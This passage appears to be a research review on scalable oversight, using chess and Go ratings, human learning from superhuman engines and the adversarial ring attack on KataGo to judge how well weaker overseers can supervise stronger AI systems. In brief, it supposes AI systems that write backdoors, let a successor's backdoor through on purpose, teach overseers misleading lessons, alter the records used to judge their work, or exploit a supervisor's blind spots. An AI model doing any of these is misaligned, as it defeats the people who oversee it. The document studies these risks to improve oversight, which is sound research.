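In Backdoor Code, the Guards started ahead. Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half of their games against the weakest Guards, although those models were 274 points apart. Most of the Guards' drop to 10.0% must therefore come from extending the lines past the tested models. The 10.0% figure may be too pessimistic, because the Houdinis improved by producing more backdoors that worked, and they can't improve this way once nearly all of them work. It would be too optimistic if more capable models also learned to hide backdoors well, which the tested models had not done.

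Each step counts as one game in these percentages, but a real overseer could run many checks and a real AI system could make many attempts, so the percentages are not the chance of keeping control of a real system. They also don't describe current practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

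### Does one number capture general ability?

A chess rating is based on the results of chess games, but the researchers use Arena ratings, which are based on votes on how good an answer looks, to predict which models will find a backdoor. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on an audit of 2 million Arena comparisons and warned that high scores may not correlate well with capability. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) adds that a ranking by preference doesn't measure how separate capabilities relate to each other. Two models could have the same Arena rating even if one is much better at reading code and the other at arguing.

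*The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives direct evidence that general ability can be a poor guide to skill at oversight. It tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task where a 20-line program reached the best possible score. The models scored 30 to 49 percentage points lower, and the more capable ones did not consistently do better (the rank correlation was 0.15). Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But the models were almost perfect once the instructions specified what to compare, so for this task the instructions mattered far more than general ability. A curve fitted to results from one set of instructions may therefore not hold for another.

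Ratings also simplify the results within a game. In Mafia, Elo reduces 196 pairings of a Guard with a Houdini to 28 ratings, so it can't represent a Guard that catches one model's tricks but misses those of another model with the same rating. Hamade and colleagues found a similar problem in chess, where a strong partner designed for one weak player did badly with another weak player of about the same strength.

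With some methods, oversight may not get harder as models improve. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studied training in which a lie detector picks out responses for expensive human review. The share of deception that went undetected fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one. This comparison held the detector's sensitivity at 99% for every model size, so it doesn't show that a detector could stay that sensitive as models improve. The trend was also noisier with less sensitive detectors.

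### What a win at one step proves

The formula multiplies the chances of winning each step, which assumes that the steps are independent, but neighbouring models may share blind spots. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time when failures are independent and 90% of the time when all three steps fail on the same cases. Shared blind spots can make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts, but adding more overseers with the same blind spot won't catch the cases they all miss.

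A more serious assumption is that a model becomes trustworthy once its Guard has won. Finding one backdoor doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it. If that model then becomes the Guard, it may deliberately let the next model's backdoor through, and the chance of successful oversight at that step could be far lower than the Guard's rating implies. None of the four games tests this, because every Guard in them is trying to win.

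Engels and colleagues considered only equally spaced steps, so unequal spacing might raise the success rates. Developers would still need a suitable model at every level, and they may not have one.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cite the framework as background, but no one appears to have replicated its curves. The closest parallel is Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, which gives seven models separate ratings as wolves and as villagers in Werewolf, a relative of Mafia. Each pair played only ten matches, so the results would be a weak test of how the two ratings change with general ability.

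### Where people would fit

The first overseer in a real chain would probably be a person, but people vote in Arena and aren't rated there. The framework therefore gives no way to tell whether a given expert is 100 or 1,000 points below a model, or whether people's skill at oversight follows the same curve.

Rated chess players could help answer the second question. In one experiment, players rated from 800 to 2400 would judge moves recommended by stronger players, some of whom had secretly been told to recommend convincing blunders. A chess engine would identify which moves were blunders. The results would show how well each group detects bad advice at gaps of 200, 400 and 800 points, and whether the weakest players are on a lower plateau where they can only guess. If players with the same rating differed widely at this task, a single scale of ability would not be enough to predict how well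 someone detects bad advice, even within chess.

The experimenter could also test a chain in which players rated 1200 judge players rated 1400, who in turn judge advice from players rated 1600, and compare it with having the players rated 1200 judge that advice directly. The predicted benefit is small, and the experimenter would need around 650 trials of each arrangement to distinguish a 58% success rate from a 50% one. Using the same positions at both steps of the chain would show whether players rated 1200 and 1400 miss the same blunders.

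Games at piece odds, in which a strong engine starts without a knight or a queen, could test the slope with less effort. The handicap gives the weaker side a built-in advantage, like A in the formula. If players 200 points apart in ordinary chess are also 200 points apart when they play an engine at knight odds, the slope is 1.

Such games might also show how much it helps to practise against a particular kind of opponent. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* wrote that Leela's odds play had improved by hundreds of Elo points in about a year, but warned that the details were uncertain. The engine trains for these games against Maia networks. A Houdini that practised against a particular kind of Guard might improve in the same way, even if its Arena rating stayed the same. It might not get that practice, though. According to the same discussion, a red team looking for weaknesses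 can try a strategy, fail and try again, while an AI system that fails and is caught is probably in a much worse position.

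## Can people learn from play that is stronger than any human's?

Experts can learn at least some superhuman play. Professional Go players made better moves once superhuman programs became available, and four chess grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions to similar puzzles. But none of the studies below tested whether players also became better at judging a stronger player's moves, which is what a supervisor has to do.

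Learning matters for supervision because it can narrow the rating gap between the supervisor and the system. The success rates that Engels and colleagues estimated assume that the supervisor's ability stays fixed, but studying the stronger system's play may improve it. Much of the gap would probably remain. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught successor of AlphaGo, and reports that no human has passed 3,900. A player at 3,900 who gained 300 points from study would still be almost 1,000 points behind. However, a supervisor only needs to understand enough of the system's play to notice when something is wrong, which doesn't require playing as well as the system.

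### Finding ideas that people don't use

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, much as Jiao and colleagues did with Maia-2. But Jiao and colleagues could label positions with concepts they already knew. Nobody can label an idea that has no name yet, so Schut and colleagues relied on AlphaZero's own preferences:

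1. They went through AlphaZero's games and kept positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. An idea that separates the two versions probably appeared late in training.
2. In each position, AlphaZero's tree search produced the line of play it liked best and several worse lines, which branched off at the first move or a little later.
3. They searched for a vector v that satisfies v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the best line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. (A vector of zeros doesn't count.) Of the vectors that qualified, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves out irrelevant information. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.
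4. They found other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's best line from a worse one. These became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

Many of the resulting vectors describe something players already know, or fit only one position. The first filter therefore tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and was tested on the rest. These students improved much more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They quickly reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

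The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. They derived a list of basic directions from each set, then tried to rebuild each concept's vector by combining directions from one list or the other. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's list gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

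A concept can pass the novelty test even if people know it, because the test compares games rather than knowledge. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Still, one of the puzzles shows what the method can find. The grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, although the same sacrifice would lose without that weakness.

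It is unclear how much of a strong network's knowledge people could learn in this way. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human concepts can be read from the program's activations, although it was trained without human games. But in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level, and found that such concepts could be read with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper ones, which contribute more to its strength. The knowledge that makes a program superhuman may therefore be the hardest to explain in human terms.

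### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues recruited four top grandmasters who had all held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

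| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With that mix of gains and losses, the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. If it is about 0.3, the average gain is still more than twice the standard error, but the concepts are not independent, because they come from only four players.

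The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the network students were compared with others trained on random positions. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the grandmasters only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players already look for such moves. The grandmasters also solved different puzzles before and after studying. The researchers assigned the puzzles at random, but with so few, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

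The experiment shows that elite players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after a short period of study, but not that they learned the concepts the method extracted. A second group of grandmasters could have served as a control by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and taking the same final test. If they had improved just as much, the improvement would not have depended on the particular concepts.

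### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a far larger sample. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The researchers then calculated a Decision Quality Index:

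DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

The index is 100 minus the gap in win probability, in percentage points, between KataGo's move and the human's. If KataGo's move leads to a 52% chance of winning and the human's to 49%, the index is 97.

Decision quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. After adjusting for the player and the move number, Shin and colleagues found that ordinary moves were 0.60 percentage points better after 2016. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this gain adds up to about 18 percentage points of winning chances against an opponent who hasn't improved.

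To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game, and subtracted its number from 60. If that was move 10, the game scored 50. Novelty scores rose after AlphaGo, even though new sequences should become harder to find early in a game as the archive grows. The table compares these novel moves with all the others, using ordinary moves before AlphaGo as the zero point.

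| Type of move | Quality before AlphaGo | Quality after AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 points |
| Novel | −0.61 points | +0.50 points |

Before AlphaGo, leaving the known sequences usually weakened a player's position, but afterwards it hardly did. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved decisions partly by encouraging players to try new moves. But a game has at most one novel move by this definition, so these moves can directly account for very little of the overall improvement. They could matter more indirectly, if they lead to positions that players handle better.

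A comparison of periods also can't rule out other causes. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides the best evidence that AI caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs when they came out and did not improve significantly, while their peers who had access did.

### Copied moves or better judgement?

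A player who memorizes a program's openings will make better moves without understanding them. Memorized moves would be of little use to a supervisor, who has to judge positions nobody has prepared. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between human and AI moves in Go has risen steeply since 2017, when a program of the new type became public, and suggests that people copy AI solutions. But agreement would also rise if players had learned to find the same moves themselves.

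Shin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after AlphaGo.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every sequence on record, but quality also rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. Those replies improved too, although a player who had only memorized the sequence would have been on their own.
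- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the archive, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If people had merely copied new sequences from programs, many of their moves would no longer have counted as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that professionals were only reciting long sequences, but they are less conclusive about shorter ones. Go players memorize local patterns, especially in the corners, and can use them even when the full-board position is new. The first test also removes only KataGo's top choice, so a memorized move that KataGo ranks second would still count as the player's own. The improvement at moves 21 to 50 therefore probably reflects both better judgement and more memorized patterns.

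Professional games often last more than 200 moves, and a study of later play found more mixed results. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fights on a board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would finally own each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They repeated this many times to build a matrix of links between parts of the board. Its largest eigenvalue, which they call strategic tension, is high when one move can affect many fights at once.

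Professionals have sustained more tension since AlphaGo than before it, but the increase began around 2008, when Go programs were improving yet still far weaker than professionals. Tension peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. High tension is not in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games have even more. Cerioli and colleagues also found that human error rates rise through the late middlegame as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals may have taken up a more complex style without gaining an engine's ability to handle it.

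### Who gains from a stronger teacher

Ordinary players had machine opponents long before AlphaGo. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied the spread of commercial chess computers. These reached Western Europe in 1977, and Western players then improved relative to Soviet players. Chess computers became widely available in the Soviet Union only after 1989, and Soviet players then began to catch up. The published article draws on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, according to Gaessler and Piezunka's summary; an earlier working paper used a larger sample.

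Many other things changed in the Soviet Union after 1989, but the pattern of gains supports the explanation. The early computers were better training partners for someone playing White, and players' results improved more with White than with Black. Only players weaker than the computers of the time gained, and those with few chess events nearby gained more. A machine seems to help most when it is stronger than the learner and good human partners are scarce.

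The condition that the machine must be stronger may explain why chess masters gained less from the recent engines than Go professionals did. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games involving the top 20 players of each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under 20 years old and the top 20 over 65. The best juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The best players overall improved gradually, with no jump after neural-network engines appeared in the late 2010s. Even Magnus Carlsen, who called AlphaZero his hero, did not play measurably better in 2018 and 2019 than in his best earlier years.

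By then, chess engines had been stronger than every human for more than a decade, and the new ones were less than 30 Elo points stronger than their predecessors. In Go, the best program before DeepMind's was still nearly 2,000 points weaker than the top professionals, so the new programs were the first from which these players could learn much. Top chess players may also be so accurate that they have little room to improve on this measure. The quality of their play fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games and the pandemic, which makes a small benefit from the new engines harder to detect.

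The accuracy of the top players rose along with the rating of the best available engine (correlation 0.75). This is weak evidence that one caused the other, because any two quantities that rose over the same four decades would be correlated.

A strong engine can show a learner the best move without teaching them how to find it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* recommends simpler advice, adapted to the player's skill, especially for beginners and intermediate players. In interviews for *Understanding Game Coaching on Gig Platforms* (2026), most coaches of competitive games doubted that AI could replace them, but some made an exception for chess. One said an engine that could also communicate would already be better than a human coach. Others thought AI would be most useful for explaining the basics to beginners, and that it could not motivate people as a coach does.

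These are opinions, and a proper test would measure how well players do later without the coach. Playing better with an AI's help doesn't show that a person has learned anything. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) makes a related distinction between augmentation, in which AI improves on what a person does alone, and synergy, which requires more than that. The unaided score is the important one for a supervisor who may have to work without trustworthy help.

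### Does better play make a better judge?

None of these studies measured whether the players who improved also became better at judging a stronger player's moves. Schut and colleagues scored whether grandmasters found AlphaZero's move, and Shin and colleagues scored the moves that professionals chose for themselves. Better players are probably better judges on average, since choosing a move involves comparing it with others. But a player can have one skill without the other. In the Deception Chess games, one player spotted both liars and still lost.

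The closest evidence is discouraging. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers were less successful at exploiting their human opponents' blunders. The computers did not make the mistakes people make when they lose concentration, so players who trained against them had less practice with such mistakes. A player has to notice a blunder before exploiting it, so training with a consistent machine may improve a person's own play while weakening one part of their ability to check someone else's. However, the players may have noticed the blunders but been worse at taking advantage of them.

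Learning from a superhuman program could also make a supervisor too trusting. Suppose that before training, a player accepts 40% of an engine's strange but good moves and 20% of its equally strange blunders. After studying AlphaZero's games, the player accepts 70% of the good moves and 50% of the blunders. The player now agrees with the engine more often on good moves, as the grandmasters did, but is no better at telling them from blunders, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 percentage points. A test that includes only good moves would show an improvement because it wouldn't measure how often the player accepts blunders.

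The danger is greater if the supervised system is also the teacher. AlphaZero had no incentive to mislead the grandmasters, and other engines can check its moves. A deceptive system could choose lessons that make its later mistakes look normal.

To test this directly, researchers could ask players to accept or reject unusual moves before and after a period of study. Half the moves would be sound and half would be blunders, according to an engine. One group would study a superhuman program's games, and another would spend the same time on games between human masters. The blunders should include both simple oversights and moves that a stronger player chose to deceive the players being tested, because practice that helps with one kind may not help with the other.

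## What does a rating leave out?

A rating summarizes a player's average results against a particular pool of opponents. Two players with the same rating can make quite different mistakes, and a program that beats every professional can still lose nearly every game to a weak opponent that has learned to exploit a particular flaw in its play. Researchers who use ratings to describe a supervisor or a supervised system assume that average results describe it well enough for their experiment.

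### Players with the same rating

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a program could recognize chess players from their moves alone. A network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and the average over 100 games describes the player. To identify an unknown player, the program averages another 100 games in the same way and picks the candidate with the closest average.

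| Candidates | Moves used | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2,844 Lichess players | Whole games | 98% |
| 2,844 Lichess players | From move 15 | 86% |
| 41,184 Lichess players | From move 15 | 54% |
| 522 players rated 1900–1999 | From move 15 | 92.5% |
| 19 players rated 1100–1199 | From move 15 | 100% |

The last two rows matter most. Smaller groups make the task easier, but a random guess among 522 players would be right only 0.2% of the time. Everyone in that group has nearly the same rating, so the program must be recognizing something other than rating.

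Much of what makes players recognizable from their games is their choice of opening. When whole games were included, a simple method that looked at only five moves from each opening identified 93% of the players. Starting at move 15 removes the memorized moves but not their effects, because an opening shapes the position long afterwards. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split individual players' games with White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the two halves were as different from each other as from other players' games. In an oversight experiment the researcher usually picks the positions, so whether players with equal ratings treat the same position differently matters more.

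Models tuned to one person come closer to showing what a rating leaves out. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the Maia network for 1900-rated players and trained a separate copy further on the games of each of 400 people, all of whom had played at least 20,000 games. The tuned networks predicted their own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the nearest standard Maia did. The advantage lasted throughout the game, including in late positions that almost never appeared in the training data.

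This method needs a lot of data. For players with 1,000 games, the tuned networks were less accurate than the standard ones (49.7% against 52.7%), probably because they overfit to so few games. The tuned networks were more accurate by about two percentage points with 5,000 games, and by about five with 40,000.

The tuned networks can also identify players. The researchers ran all 400 networks on 100 games by one person and chose the one that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player 98% of the time. A difference of five percentage points in accuracy is enough because it adds up over many moves. If the player makes 3,000 moves in 100 games, a network that is right 55% of the time predicts about 1,650 of them correctly, compared with about 1,500 for one that is right 50% of the time. Chance typically moves each total by only about 27.

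When the researchers used only blunders, accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%. Players with similar ratings therefore seem to make their own characteristic mistakes, although some of these may be habitual errors in favourite openings. If these players also overlook different mistakes when they check someone else's moves, they could differ greatly as supervisors despite their similar ratings. Suppose one 1500-rated player catches 80% of tactical blunders and 40% of endgame blunders, and another does the reverse. Both score 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, but if the supervised system blunders only in endgames, the second player catches twice as many of its blunders.

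### Learning a style from twenty games

Few people have played 5,000 games online. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of games needed to about 20 with a system called Maia4All. It builds on Maia-2, which stores one learned vector for each rating band. Maia4All first replaces these with a separate vector for each of a set of very active "prototype" players, trained together with the rest of the model. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes with the most similar play and averages their vectors. Training then adjusts only this average to fit the new player's moves.

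The test of Maia4All covered 110 players who were not prototypes, with 2,048 positions from each. Maia-2 predicted 51.5% of their moves. Tuning it directly on about 20 games per player raised this to 51.9%, while Maia4All reached 53.2%. With 500 games per player it reached 53.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first 20. Starting from the vector for the player's rating instead of from similar prototypes gave 52.5%, which suggests that information about whom a player resembles improves predictions beyond what the rating provides.

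Adding one more person takes 20 games, but according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), each prototype needs about 2,500. The network that matches players to prototypes also identified players from about 20 games 89% of the time, but all 1,100 candidates were prototypes it had trained on.

Carlson tried to separate style from strength in Matilda, the system that adjusts Maia-3's predictions using Stockfish. Each player gets a vector of 32 numbers, while the rest of the system stays fixed. Maia-3 already receives the player's rating, so the vector should only need to record what the rating leaves out. To check this, Carlson tried to predict players' ratings from their vectors, which explained 12% of the variation in ratings among players from 1000 to 2500 and 16% among those above 2500. The separation is good but incomplete, and his test would miss any information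 about strength that a weighted sum of the 32 numbers can't capture.

Adding the vectors improved Matilda's predictions only a little. The average of −log p improved by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Above 2500, the share of moves it predicted correctly hardly changed. Carlson concludes that style is a preference among reasonable moves. Personal information may also add less to a model like Maia-3, which takes the last few positions as input and may already infer some of a player's habits from them.

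A new player's vector becomes useful after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. Starting from prototypes, as Maia4All does, makes it useful immediately, but the vectors then reflect strength as well as style, explaining 48% of the variation in ratings. Carlson's main results for Go concern the search component rather than player vectors, so they don't show whether style and strength can be separated equally well in Go.

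These results are a reason to recruit several human supervisors in each rating band and report how much they differ. They are also a reason for caution about using Maia-3 as a substitute for people. A model of all 1500-rated players mixes many people's habits, so it probably lacks the consistent blind spots of any one player. A supervised system could learn to exploit a person's blind spot, and an experiment with the mixed model would not reveal this.

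The same methods threaten privacy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that these methods could link a player's anonymous account to a public one, even with names removed from the data. Players can make identification harder by using different openings on each account, but this takes some effort. According to the work on tuned models, someone could also practise against a model of a particular person before playing them. Researchers who publish the moves of paid participants should therefore not promise anonymity just because the file contains no names.

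### When strength is not a ladder

Suppose that A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. The Elo formula predicts that A will usually beat B only if A has the higher rating. B must likewise be above C, and C above A:

r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A

No three ratings satisfy this. Elo's best fit gives all three players the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points each time. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) attributes this limitation to using a single number for strength. An extension called multidimensional Elo can represent such cycles by giving each player additional numbers.

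Elo can also go wrong without any cycle. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C equally often, Elo multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. In practice, A might beat C only 80% of the time, so Elo would rank the players correctly but overstate the gap between A and C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo fails on some simple games without cycles, and offers an alternative that predicted results in real games better. The problem is most serious for large rating gaps, which researchers seldom measure directly.

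Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each one beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player first announces an identification number through the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle this long. The researchers acknowledge that people are unlikely to play this way, so the result reflects the rules of Go more than how people play it.

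Their hypothesis about realistic play is more useful. They compare a game to a spinning top, with strength as its height and the number of cycles as its width. Very weak players lose to almost everyone, and very strong ones have few good ways to play left, so cycles should be most common among players of middling strength. They tested this on small games, such as Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, using about 1,000 simple programs per game. They also used results from 900 versions of the StarCraft II program AlphaStar. All of these games had roughly the predicted shape, but the tests did not include full-size Go or chess.

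Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, 2021) looked for the same shape in human chess, using records from Lichess and another server. They grouped players into narrow rating ranges, calculated the average result between each pair of ranges, and counted the sets of three ranges that formed a cycle. Cycles were most common between ratings of 1300 and 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

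This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The cycles in chess are between rating ranges, and averaging over everyone in a range hides most differences between individuals. One range also counted as beating another if its average result was at all above zero, so two ranges of almost equal strength could form part of a cycle by chance. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles explain why many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, because they have to learn to deal with many styles. But most players have ratings in that range, so many would be stuck there even if cycles had no effect.

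None of these studies measures how far a rating misleads in an ordinary pairing of two people. An experimenter can check this directly by having every participant play every other and comparing each result with the Elo prediction. With 100 games per pair, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it is only just distinguishable from an even result. Ten participants would have to play 4,500 games in total, which is easy for programs but too many for most human volunteers. A precaution that takes fewer games is to test supervisors against several systems of equal strength that play in different ways. In the experiments by Hamade and colleagues, strong partners failed with an unfamiliar weak player, which shows why one system per rating is not enough.

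### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

In the most dramatic known cycle in Go, KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat an adversarial program, and that program beats KataGo.

In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo, which they left unchanged. When searching for a move, the adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, and the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined about ten million positions per move.

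By the Elo formula, a score of 97% would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. Yet it plays Go badly, and ordinary amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to make one particular mistake. It lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays near 100% until it is too late to save the ring. A human opponent would usually see the danger in time.

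Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public Go server, without computer help during play. The adversary therefore doesn't win only through tiny adjustments that no person could reproduce.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. After each one, they trained new adversaries against the improved program.

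| Defence | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding hand-made examples of the attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo and the adversary in turn | 81% |
| Replacing the usual type of network with a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences protected against some known attacks, but the new adversaries still won most of their games, usually with another version of the ring attack. Training on examples of an attack can therefore teach a program to handle those examples without teaching it to handle the attack in general. The programs differed in more than their defences, so the percentages don't show which defence is best.

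The vision transformer tested one explanation for the flaw. KataGo's usual network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer, which might make it hard to keep track of a large ring. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it failed too, which suggests that the type of network is not the whole cause.

### Is the flaw specific to Go?

The ring attack depends on how groups of stones live and die in Go, so it has no direct equivalent in chess. There seems to be no known attack that lets an otherwise weak program beat a leading chess engine this reliably. Chess engines may be better protected because searching a few moves ahead often reveals threats in chess, while a ring in Go can take dozens of moves to surround. Researchers may also have attacked chess engines less persistently.

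However, there are signs that the problem extends beyond KataGo. The adversary won a few percent of its games against two other strong Go programs without further training, and Pelrine adapted the method to beat one of them, Leela Zero. Czarnecki and colleagues mention similar weaknesses outside Go. Human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2. AlphaStar's developers expected such weaknesses and trained special opponents to find them.

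All these programs learned largely by playing against themselves or related programs. This makes them very strong in the positions that such games produce, but gives them little practice in positions that none of these players would enter. Czarnecki and colleagues show that training against a sufficiently large and varied set of opponents can keep a program from cycling through strategies without improving, at least in simplified games. The failed defences suggest that nobody had yet made that set varied enough for Go. The ring is specific to Go, but its likely cause, too little variety in training, could affect superhuman systems in other fields.

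Researchers can learn little from a high rating about how a supervised system behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. If the system makes no serious mistake in 100 ordinary games, an experimenter can be 95% confident that it makes one in fewer than about 3% of such games. That bound doesn't apply to games against an opponent who has practised finding the system's mistakes. To measure the failure rate in those games, researchers have to give an adversary time to train against the system, and report the result separately from the rating. They should also state how much training the adversary had, since a short, unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of safety.

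The same flaw affects the many Go studies that use KataGo to grade moves, because KataGo can give a wrong evaluation with near certainty when a position contains a ring of stones. Such positions are rare in ordinary human games, so the effect on studies of professionals is probably small. The effect could be large in an experiment where the supervised system benefits from misleading the judge. Checking the grades with a second engine helps only partly, because other Go programs have the same weakness. For positions with large rings, a strong human player may be a better judge than an engine that would beat that player in a normal game.

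Supervisors can have exploitable weaknesses too. Someone who loses to a trick can recognize it the next time, but a fixed network keeps making the same mistake until its developers retrain it. If Maia-3 stands in for a human supervisor and the supervised system trains against it for thousands of games, the system may learn to exploit a weakness that no 1500-rated person has. Repeating the final test with people of that rating would show whether this had happened.

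## How far do findings from games carry over to open-ended work?

Experimental designs from chess and Go carry over to open-ended work better than numerical results do. Researchers have tried weak-to-strong training, debate and assisted judgement on language tasks, and a method that helps on one task often does little on another. A performance gap recovered (PGR) score or a success rate from chess is therefore a poor guide to results in medicine, law or research.

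### What games have that most work lacks

| Feature of chess and Go | Results that depend on it | What open-ended work usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Debates that play a disputed move out to the end; engines that improve by playing themselves | Actions that nobody anticipated |
| A short list of legal actions | Move-matching accuracy; majority votes among players | Countless ways to write the same answer |
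| A clear goal | Win-probability loss; moves chosen to suit a weaker partner | Several goals, which people weigh differently |
| One scale of skill | Models of players at a given rating; curves for the rating gap | Job titles, exam results and years of experience |
| An answer key stronger than every participant | PGR; tests of whether people catch blunders or bad advice | Experts who disagree, or results that arrive years later |

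In the transcendence experiment, models outplayed the people they learned from because the players' votes for the right move added up. Votes can only add up if people with the same idea produce exactly the same move, which is why the short list of legal moves matters. Two good doctors, by contrast, may write treatment plans that don't share a single sentence, so someone has to decide whether the plans agree before counting them, and a weak judge may get that wrong.

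Fixed rules limit what a stronger player can do in a game. A chess engine can't win by editing the tournament results, but an AI system that works on a computer may find a way to alter the records used to judge its work.

The most serious problem is that open-ended work has no answer key. Most of the experiments could still be run, but nobody could tell whether the supervision had worked. Sandwiching solves this by having experts judge the results at the end, which only works while the experts are still better than the model.

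### The same methods on three kinds of task

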